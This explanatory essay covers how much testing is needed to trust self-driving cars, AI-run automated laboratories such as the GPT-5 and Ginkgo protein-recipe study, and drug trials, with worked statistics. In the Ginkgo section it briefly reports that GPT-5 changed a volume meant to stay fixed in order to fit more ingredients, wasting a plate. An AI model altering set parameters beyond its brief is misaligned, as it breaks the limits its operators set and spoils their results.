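By August 2026 Waymo's cars had been in three fatal collisions, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two of them, a human driver rear-ended an empty Waymo. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an empty Waymo. Nobody has held Waymo's cars responsible for any of the three.

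The third collision happened in August, so two fall within the 271.3 million miles. Two fatal crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human figure of 1.09. Leaving out the two crashes would lower the upper limit to 1.1, but the comparison would be unfair because the human figure includes deaths for which the surviving driver wasn't to blame.

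The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death, but a tally kept for each car would count the crash twice. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. With three fatal crashes, it would need about 710 million miles to show a rate below 1.09 by this rough count. At four million miles a week, it would reach that total in the second half of 2028, and the estimate assumes no more fatal crashes.

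### Buses, floods and closed lanes

A low average crash rate can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. In late 2025, Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped school buses, once while a student was still in the road. Waymo updated its software and recalled about 3,000 cars. Waymo's safety chief said the update had raised performance around buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

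A year later, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations the agency knew of came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

By the rule of three, showing that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses would take 3,000 encounters with them and no violations. Driving millions of miles at night or during school holidays would not add to those encounters.

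Closed freeway lanes caused similar trouble. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and paused freeway rides in May 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that the company recalled 3,871 cars in June after at least 13 had driven onto closed freeways. Freeway rides resumed in July. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company also stopped freeway service in other states.

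According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. It was still working on the closed-lane fix. Federal investigators are examining a January collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

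Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so they would not appear in its injury statistics even if the statistics covered freeways. California's regulator nevertheless considered the cars an imminent hazard to construction workers. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that will eventually kill someone.

These cases also show how long a round can take. Waymo needed about four months, from the July restart to the November ban, to learn that its freeway fix was inadequate, no matter how quickly its engineers had written it.

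### Getting by with fewer miles

A fleet can drive fewer miles if researchers count something more common than deaths. When the RAND study came out, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever is driving. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet needs about a seventieth of the miles to measure their rate.

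Using crashes as a proxy for deaths works if fewer crashes mean proportionally fewer deaths. Proxy measures in medicine often rely on a similar assumption. But self-driving cars may have a different mix of crashes than human drivers. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The effect on deaths depends on which crashes tend to kill people, including whether they involve pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect. So far the proxy looks encouraging, since Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general.

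Another option is to drive in a simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can learn a lot from each past death this way. However, people had caused all of these crashes, so the test couldn't reveal the kinds of mistakes that only the software would make. Engineers also have to guess how the other driver would have reacted if the first car had braked earlier.

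*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that can estimate a crash rate because it generates ordinary traffic instead of replaying selected scenes. In about 6,000 runs, a publicly available driving program called Autoware Universe crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as a human driver. Simulation is a quick and harmless way to find out that a program isn't ready. But the researchers gave the program the exact positions of the objects around it, so the test didn't cover mistakes in recognising them.

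A simulator tests only the situations it can represent. Suppose a car would cause 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, 0.5 from situations in the simulator and 0.3 from ones that nobody thought to include. A trillion simulated miles could measure the 0.5 very precisely without measuring the 0.3 at all. Engineers can add situations such as flooded roads and patrol cars once they know about them, but they often learn about them from a failure on a real road.

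Developers can also release cars in stages, which limits the harm from faults they haven't found. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and tests on closed courses before moving to public roads. In Denver, the cars drove first with staff behind the wheel and then empty, before the planned opening to passengers.

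A small stage can only catch common faults, though. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. At the human rate, it would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average, with a 15% chance of having none. Evidence from other cities helps, but only to the extent that Atlanta resembles them.

### When the software changes

After every software update, it is also unclear how much the old miles still count. Starting again from zero would be too strict, since most of the program's behaviour probably stays the same. It would also mean that no version ever reached 275 million miles, because Waymo changes its software far more often than every 16 months. But Waymo's statistics combine all versions, so a new fault could easily be hard to see in the totals.

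Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles mean about one every 23 weeks at the current rate of driving. If an update tripled the risk, there would be one every eight weeks, and the change could take many months to notice. Waymo therefore checks each version against separate safety criteria before release. Its mileage shows that this process has worked well on average, but evidence about the version now on the road would be stronger.

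### Tests for other machines

The same arithmetic applies to a chemical plant, a surgical robot or a lift. A valve that is allowed to fail only once in 100,000 uses needs 300,000 tests without a failure. If each test takes ten seconds, one test bench can finish them in 35 days. If each test costs $1,000, the programme costs $300 million, even if designing a good valve took only a few dozen prototypes. Engineers can't build up a record of failures when the first one leaves no chance to try again.

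Engineers often avoid such huge numbers of tests by testing parts separately. If a machine has two brakes and each fails once in 1,000 uses, both fail together only once in a million uses, provided the failures are independent. Engineers can then test each brake 3,000 times instead of testing the pair three million times.

Software makes this harder, because copies of the same program share the same faults. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. The regulator estimated that 100% of them had the defect (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). Waymo could send an interim fix to the whole fleet at once, but a second copy of the old program in each car wouldn't have kept the car out of the water.

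## Automated laboratories: 36,000 reactions in six rounds

A failed reaction in a drop of liquid harms nobody, so a laboratory can run thousands of trials at a failure rate that nobody would accept on a public road. In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results go back to the software. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published the results of a large test in which the language model GPT-5 chose the experiments for such a laboratory.

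### Recipes for a glowing protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins outside living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, keep the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA that encodes the protein they want. The mixture also needs amino acids, salts, an energy source and other chemicals. These ingredients affect one another, so a good recipe is hard to find by reasoning alone.

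Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, asked GPT-5 for recipes that would make a gram of protein as cheaply as possible. Their test protein glows green, so a machine can work out the yield from the brightness. Each round had three steps:

1. GPT-5 designs plates with 384 small wells, which hold 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls. A program rejects any design that the robots can't carry out.
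2. Robots mix 20 microlitres in each well, usually keep the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measure the glow.
3. Software sends the yields to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs the next plates.

The study numbers its rounds from Step 0 to Step 5.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results to work from |
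| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA template and extract, web access, analysis tools, the previous best recipe |
| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from Step 3 |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of selecting designs |

The six rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 recipes, although Smith and colleagues give 29,527 recipes for the same rounds. Their headline totals for six months are larger, at over 580 plates, 36,000 recipes and almost 150,000 data points. Most of those data points are repeats, since testing 36,000 recipes four times each gives 144,000 measurements.

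The best recipe made protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also yielded 3.04 grams per litre, up from 2.39. The ingredients for one well of this recipe cost less than three cents, not counting the plate, the machines or the staff.

### Where the saving came from

The cost per gram of protein is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the number of grams it yields. The previous recipe cost $1,676 a litre, and the new figures imply a cost of about $1,283, which is 23% less. The new mixture also produced 27% more protein.

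Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous recipe, which used 30% extract and 8.7 nanomolar DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure set these amounts at 25% and 5 nanomolar for every reaction, so GPT-5 chose only the other chemicals. Their cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, or from about $144 to $79 per litre, which is only a sixth of the $393 saved on each litre. But GPT-5's choices may have mattered more than this suggests, because the chemicals had to support a high yield with less extract and DNA.

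It is also unclear how much of the higher yield came from the recipe. The comparison uses the previous record-holders' published yield, not a new measurement of their recipe with Ginkgo's extract. If Ginkgo's extract was better, the old recipe might also have yielded more with it.

The largest improvement came in Step 3, when several things changed together. Staff had switched to a different DNA template and improved the extract after Step 2. GPT-5 then got a computer, web access, more detailed measurements and the paper with the previous best recipe. These overlapping changes make the gains hard to attribute, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also points out. The experiment had no comparison arm without GPT-5. In each round, the researchers could have given one plate to a standard optimisation program and another to random variations on the best recipe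 so far. This would have taken 12 of the 480 plates.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 contributed useful ideas. Before it saw the earlier paper, it suggested several ingredients critical to that paper's savings, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. Costs also fell and yields rose in Step 4, when the set-up was much the same as in Step 3. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the previous record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

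GPT-5's explanations are less certain than its recipes. In Step 5, reactions with the chemical spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 without it. But GPT-5 chose which recipes contained spermidine and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's explanations plausible but say further experiments are needed to test them.

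The plates were also an imperfect proxy for the final test. Staff measured the $422 recipe by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, or about $4,400 a gram. Of the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield in the plates came fifth in the tubes. The plates could still have been informative, since the plate measurements for that recipe varied a lot and all six recipes had already done well. But a recipe tuned to the plates might not be the best one for another container.

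The results may not carry over to other proteins either. When the researchers used one of the top recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six were visible on a gel, a standard laboratory test. A more sensitive test detected nine.

### Six months for five days of incubation

Six 20-hour incubations take five days. Some lasted up to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy, but six of that length would still take only seven and a half days. If the project lasted about 180 days and the plates in each round incubated together, incubation took less than 5% of the time.

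GPT-5 wasn't the cause of the delay. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told Scientific American that it could analyse the data and propose new experiments in the time it takes a person to get coffee and log in. Smith and colleagues don't give a timetable, but they describe several other jobs that must have taken time:

- Early in Step 0, copies of the same recipe differed by more than 40%. Staff changed the stock solutions and tested by hand whether they dispensed properly, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.
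- Staff bought the ingredients that GPT-5 asked for, where they were commercially available.
- The new extract required growing bacteria, freezing them, breaking them open and spinning the result in a centrifuge twice. An outside company produced the DNA.
- Staff retested the best recipes from Step 3 in tubes by hand.

The robots also needed time to fill and measure the plates. If they had started one plate every hour, day and night, the 480 plates would have taken 20 days.

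The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and the first three took about 40 days each. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science, and these figures support that. A laboratory that needed two days per round for everything except incubation could have finished all six rounds in 17 days.

### Choosing the next experiment

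When rounds take weeks, it is worth a lot of computing to choose the right experiments. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and for each untested recipe the model gives a predicted yield *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*. The uncertainty is small for recipes similar to ones already tested and large for unfamiliar ones. A formula then scores how useful each test would be. A common choice is the expected improvement over the best yield so far, *b*:

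expected improvement = (*μ* − *b*)Φ(*z*) + *σφ*(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*.

Suppose the best yield so far is 2.0 grams per litre. The model predicts 2.1 for one recipe, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 1.9 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.6. The expected improvement is 0.11 for the safer recipe and 0.19 for the uncertain one. The uncertain recipe will probably yield less than 2.0, but it is the better one to test because it could yield much more.

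A researcher who wants an explanation rather than a good recipe can use expected information gain instead. This is the average amount by which an experiment reduces uncertainty, measured in bits:

gain = *H*(before) − average *H*(after), where *H* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

The sum runs over the possible explanations, each with probability *p*. For the coating that cracks somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, testing at 500 degrees gives one bit, while testing at 100 degrees gives only 0.47 because the sample will probably survive. The halving search therefore picks the most informative test each time.

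Automated laboratories have been used for years both to test hypotheses and to search for useful compounds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a machine for each task. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between rival hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve looked for promising drug compounds.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose rival hypotheses, then picks the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. For example, if two laws predict the same reaction speed at low concentrations but only one predicts a slowdown at high concentrations, the system tests a high concentration. It needed two to five times fewer experiments than the strongest alternatives.

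The experiments were simulations without noise, though, and the system found the right law in only 35% of the chemistry tasks. With noise, the most useful test isn't always the one where predictions disagree most. If two predictions differ by ten units and the measurement error is 20, a single test reveals little, while a difference of five units with an error of one would almost certainly show which was right.

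### A language model against Bayesian optimisation

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that the Ginkgo study lacked, on a much simpler task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target, measured by how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each try took about five minutes, and each method had 48 tries per target. Claude Opus 5 could write and run code, but its instructions called the volumes *x* and the measurements *y*, without mentioning colour.

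| Target | Tries with Bayesian optimisation | Tries with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

Part of the difference comes from how the two methods started. The Bayesian program's first 12 tries were random mixtures. Claude tried an equal mixture of the four liquids, then each liquid by itself, and fitted simple equations to the results.

This suited the task well, because the light a dye absorbs is roughly proportional to its concentration. If the proportion were exact, measuring the four pure liquids would be enough to calculate the right mixture, since three wavelengths and a fixed total volume give four equations for four unknown volumes. The Bayesian program used a flexible model that had to learn this pattern from the data. A chemist could have given it the equations, which might have closed much of the gap.

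The test used three targets, with one run per method on each, so it is weak evidence that language models are better at choosing experiments in general. It is better evidence that a language model can find a suitable kind of equation without being told which kind to use. That could save many trials when a simple equation exists, but a protein recipe with 20 interacting ingredients may not have one.

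In the first three rounds of the Ginkgo study, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the lab tested them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so the researchers couldn't establish that the scores helped.

### How few rounds could be enough

The dye robot could use every result before its next try, while Ginkgo's robots ran thousands of recipes before GPT-5 received the results. In theory, the loss from working in a few large rounds can be small. Perchet and colleagues proved this in 2016 for a choice between two options, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* extended the result in 2019 to any fixed number of options.

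Both measure regret, the total shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time. With *T* trials in *M* rounds, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

*T*<sup>1/(2 − 2<sup>1−*M*</sup>)</sup>

For 36,000 trials, this gives:

| Rounds | Power of *T* | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 401 |
| 6 | 0.508 | 206 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 190 |

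The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful. Six rounds come within about 10% of the result for an unlimited number, provided the learner chooses the size of each round well. With three rounds, the first would have about 400 trials, the second 7,600 and the third 28,000. The first round is the smallest because early trials often go to poor options, so the learner should limit how many it makes before looking at the results.

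GPT-5's first round was one of its largest, with 7,502 recipes. Testing so many at the start may be reasonable, because in a laboratory a bad recipe costs about the same to test as a good one, and only the best recipe at the end matters. Regret counts every poor choice as a loss, so it is the right measure for a doctor testing treatments on patients but not for this kind of search.

The theory also assumes a fixed list of options, few compared with the number of trials. It assumes that each option's average result stays the same and that choosing one doesn't affect what happens next. GPT-5 had a practically endless list of recipes, so it had to assume that similar recipes give similar yields. Staff also added ingredients and changed the extract partway through, so an old result may not hold for the same recipe in a new extract.

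The guarantee therefore applies best to fine-tuning, where people have already chosen the ingredients and equipment. It doesn't cover research in which each stage makes the next one possible. A chemist developing a five-stage synthesis can't properly study the last stage until the fourth produces something to work with. A fixed number of limited rounds may not be enough for this, just as it may not be enough for learning the endgame in chess.

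### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

Ginkgo's robots could measure success by brightness, but A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had to check whether each powder it made was the intended compound. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, published in 2023, describes a system that devises recipes for compounds predicted by computer, using published recipes as a guide. Robots mix and heat the powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the target's expected pattern and adjusts the recipe if they don't match. The researchers reported making 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

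Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials were new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds in which two elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had put each element in its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. That ordering would make a new crystal structure, but the X-ray diffraction pattern may not show whether it is present if the two elements scatter X-rays similarly. Other products looked more like mixtures of known compounds.

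Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, defended the results but accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, according to Chemistry World. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues upheld 36 of 40 successes after analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data, which made the success rate 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science.

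The correction largely settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour. It doesn't settle what all the powders were, since Leeman and colleagues thought most of the identifications were wrong and Szymanski and colleagues stand by 36. Chemists would need other measurements to identify the powders whose X-ray patterns fit more than one candidate.

A-Lab ran for 17 days, but the correction came more than two years after the original paper. People can recheck 40 compounds by hand, but at the reported rate the laboratory would produce nearly 900 a year. Unless checking improves, faster production mostly adds to the number of doubtful results. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) argues that such a laboratory can show that it made or improved something by a stated measurement, but researchers need further evidence to claim a new material or a general mechanism.

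### Which parts of the work are automatic

In the Ginkgo study, people and machines divided the work as follows:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal, the protein and the measurement | People |
| Writing the robots' procedures and the program that checks designs | People |
| Designing recipes and suggesting ingredients | GPT-5 |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring in plates | Robots |
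| Analysing yields and proposing explanations | GPT-5, with some guidance from people |
| Preparing and loading materials | People |
| Reducing noise, improving the extract and DNA | People, partly prompted by GPT-5's notes on noise |
| Retesting in tubes | People |

GPT-5 was reliable at its own tasks. Smith and colleagues found serious faults in only two of its 480 plates, both of which were wasted. In one, GPT-5 changed a volume that was supposed to stay fixed, to make room for more ingredients. In the other, a mistake in converting units left the wells with only glucose and ribose, so they produced no protein.

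More of the human tasks may be automated. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, though it still needs an expert's supervision. King also thinks people still have better practical knowledge of laboratory work and are better at recognising which questions are important rather than merely easy to work on.

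For now, these laboratories are most useful when people can state the goal as a number, machines can measure it within a day or so, and the experiments use ingredients and equipment already in place. Many problems in chemistry and biology fit this description, and a laboratory that tests thousands of recipes for each could save researchers years of repetitive work. It would be less useful for finding out why a recipe works, or for improving parts of the process that the robots can't vary. In the Ginkgo study, extract and DNA still account for over 90% of the cost of the best recipe. Making better extract means growing new batches of bacteria, which GPT-5 couldn't test by changing what went into the wells.

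## Drug trials: years of waiting and imperfect substitutes

A machine can measure within a day how much protein a recipe makes. Finding out whether a drug slows a lung disease takes longer, because doctors have to give it to patients and wait to see how the disease develops. A clinical trial is a whole study, and each patient in it counts as one trial in the sense used so far.

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 tests the benefit in hundreds or thousands of patients. Each phase takes at least one round of testing, because the company needs its results to decide whether and how to run the next phase.

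### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs with a median survival of three to four years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how this worked. Software ranked proteins using gene activity in patients' lung tissue, networks of interacting genes, and the text of papers and grant applications. The top candidate was TNIK, which is involved in several processes that drive scarring. Nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first promising molecules bound tightly but broke down too fast in liver tests, so the chemists improved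 them.

The researchers had a candidate drug about 18 months after they began looking for a target. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says human testing began 30 months into the project, while AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* says the first human tests were completed by then. According to Insilico Medicine (2025), its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years. Each project made and tested only 60 to 200 molecules. This is the company's own comparison, but it suggests that AI saved at least a year and a lot of laboratory work.

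After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, 71 patients at 22 sites in China joined a small, early phase 2 trial, known as phase 2a. They were randomly assigned to different doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety.

| Group | Patients | Patients with any adverse event | Patients with a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
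| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The trial also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average, with a 95% interval from 10.9 to 185.9. The placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. Insilico reports that the effect increased with the dose.

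These intervals imply a difference of about 119 millilitres between the groups, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 250. So the drug may work well, but chance could also explain the result. Of the 18 patients on the most promising dose, 7 had a serious event, although Insilico described such events as rare.

The placebo result also shows how much one patient's readings can affect the average in such a small group. Healio's *Topline results* (2024) gave the placebo group's loss as 62.3 millilitres, three times the figure published later. One placebo patient had two readings before treatment that differed by more than 600 millilitres. In a group of 17, an error of that size shifts the average by about 35 millilitres.

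The first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib received the drug on 9 September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. The drug could then reach patients in 2029 or 2030.

### Where the months go

Each patient in the phase 2a trial took the drug for less than three months, but the next trial began 39 months after that one began.

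| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 71 patients, from June 2023 | 9 months |
| Finishing treatment and checks, to August 2024 | 5 months |
| Analysis before the first announcement, to November 2024 | 3 months |
| Publication, talks with regulators and preparing phase 3, to September 2026 | 22 months |

Biology determines how long patients must take the drug before an effect shows. IPF progresses over years and FVC varies between measurements, so a trial needs many months to distinguish a slower decline from noise. The last stage includes raising money, agreeing on a design with regulators and signing up hospitals, so its length depends mostly on institutions. Faster analysis could have saved at most three months.

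In phase 2a, each centre enrolled about one patient every 2.8 months. At that rate, 47 centres would need 19 months to enrol 320 patients, and the last patient would finish a year later, 31 months after the start. Analysis and regulatory review would account for the rest of Xu's three to four years. Doubling the number of centres could shorten recruitment by nine or ten months, but each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment.

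*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, from the American biotechnology trade group BIO (2021), gives durations and success rates for 2011 to 2020. The costs below are averages in 2013 dollars from *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016).

| Stage | Average duration | Chance of moving on | Cost per drug tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | $25 million |
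| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | $255 million |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% | not estimated |

Multiplying the four chances gives about 8%, so companies have to start nearly 13 drugs for each one approved. At these costs, the trials for all of them come to about $1.2 billion, of which the successful drug's trials account for only $340 million. The rest pays for finding out that the other drugs don't work or aren't safe. A company that halved the time it takes to design a molecule would still face the same 10.5 years and the same failures.

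AI could save much more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, but there is little evidence so far that it does. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 21 successes among the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, and four among the ten that had completed phase 2. The phase 1 success rate is better than usual. With only ten drugs in phase 2, the true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which ranges from worse than usual to more than twice the usual rate. According to AJMC, no AI-discovered drug had made it through phase 3 as of June 2025.

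The difference between the phases would make sense if AI is already good at designing molecules the body tolerates. Success in Phase 2 also depends on whether blocking the chosen protein helps against the disease, which is much harder to learn from existing data.

### A better test or more candidates

In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods allowed a chemist to make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year. Later, testing them became about ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation based on how well early tests predict what happens in patients.

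In their model, every candidate has a score on a test, perhaps in cells or mice, and a true benefit in patients. The correlation between the two, *ρ*, is the test's predictive validity. At *ρ* = 1 the test ranks candidates exactly as patients' results would, and at *ρ* = 0 it is no better than a lottery. If both quantities follow bell curves, a candidate with test score *y* has this chance of reaching the required benefit *r*:

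chance = Φ((*ρy* − *r*)/√(1 − *ρ*²))

Scores and benefits are in standard deviations from the average, and Φ is again the area under the bell curve to the left.

Suppose 1% of candidates would help patients enough, which makes *r* 2.33. A company develops a candidate that just makes the top 1 in 1,000 on the test, so *y* is 3.09. With *ρ* = 0.4, its expected benefit is 0.4 × 3.09 = 1.24, which is 1.09 below *r*. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.92, so the candidate would have to exceed its expected benefit by 1.19 standard deviations, and the chance of that is 12%.

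| Correlation with benefit | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.1% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 30% | 41% |

At a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 12% to 18%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 has the same effect without extra screening. At a correlation of 0.1, screening a hundred times as many candidates helps less than raising the correlation to 0.2. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates.

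Using several mediocre tests in a row is a poor substitute for using one good test. In one example, researchers have to screen 14 candidates to find one good drug if they use a test with a correlation of 0.9 with patients' results, but 70 if they use three tests with correlations of 0.6. Adding a second test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and is only weakly related to patients' results.

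This is the main reason cheap trials on a stand-in may not help. An AI model that perfectly predicts the result of a test on cells gives that result faster, but its predictions are no better a guide to how patients will respond than the test itself. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because winning a simulated game of chess is the same as winning a real one.

Cheap screening is very valuable when the test is good. At a correlation of 0.9, a candidate in the top 1 in 1,000 has an 85% chance of success. AI could also improve the tests themselves, for example by finding which measurements in human tissue best predict patients' results. But checking such an improvement requires results from patients, which take years to collect.

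Scannell and Bosley's arithmetic is more certain than their explanation of why costs rose. They suspect that once a test has produced effective drugs for a disease, researchers move on to diseases that lack a good test. They can't show this directly, because measuring precisely how well a test's results correlate with results in people would mean giving people many drug candidates, including bad ones. Higher standards could also explain part of the rising cost, since a new drug has to improve on those already available. In the model, this raises *r* and makes good candidates rarer.

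### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a clinical trial uses in place of what matters to patients, such as how long they live. FVC is one. For rentosertib, FVC after 12 weeks stands in for FVC after a year, which in turn stands in for survival and everyday health.

Ziritaxestat, another drug for IPF, shows how this can fail. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, those on the drug gained 25 millilitres of FVC and those on placebo lost 70, according to *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*. Two phase 3 trials then enrolled 1,306 patients. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that both stopped early because the drug didn't slow the decline in FVC and more patients died on it than on placebo.

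A longer phase 2 trial doesn't always prevent this. Pamrevlumab reduced the decline in FVC by about 70% in a 48-week phase 2 trial, but failed in phase 3. Luck probably contributes, because companies tend to continue with the drugs that did best in small trials. Promising results at this stage aren't rare. HCPLive's *GRI-0621 Improves FVC, Reduces Fibrotic Biomarkers in IPF* (2026) describes a 12-week trial with 35 patients in which another drug beat placebo by 99 millilitres, close to rentosertib's 119.

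Still, 12 weeks of FVC data can be informative enough to justify a larger trial, though not to replace one. In phase 2, nerandomilast nearly stopped the decline in FVC over 12 weeks. It also slowed the decline over a year in phase 3, though patients still lost lung function. American regulators approved it in October 2025.

FVC also can't reveal harm to other organs. *Beyond attenuation* describes a drug called BMS-986020 that slowed the decline in FVC over 26 weeks, but its developers stopped the trial because of liver problems and three cases of gallbladder inflammation.

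Many heart patients once died because doctors relied on a surrogate. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them encainide or flecainide, which suppressed the irregular beats. Researchers later compared deaths in a randomised trial. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

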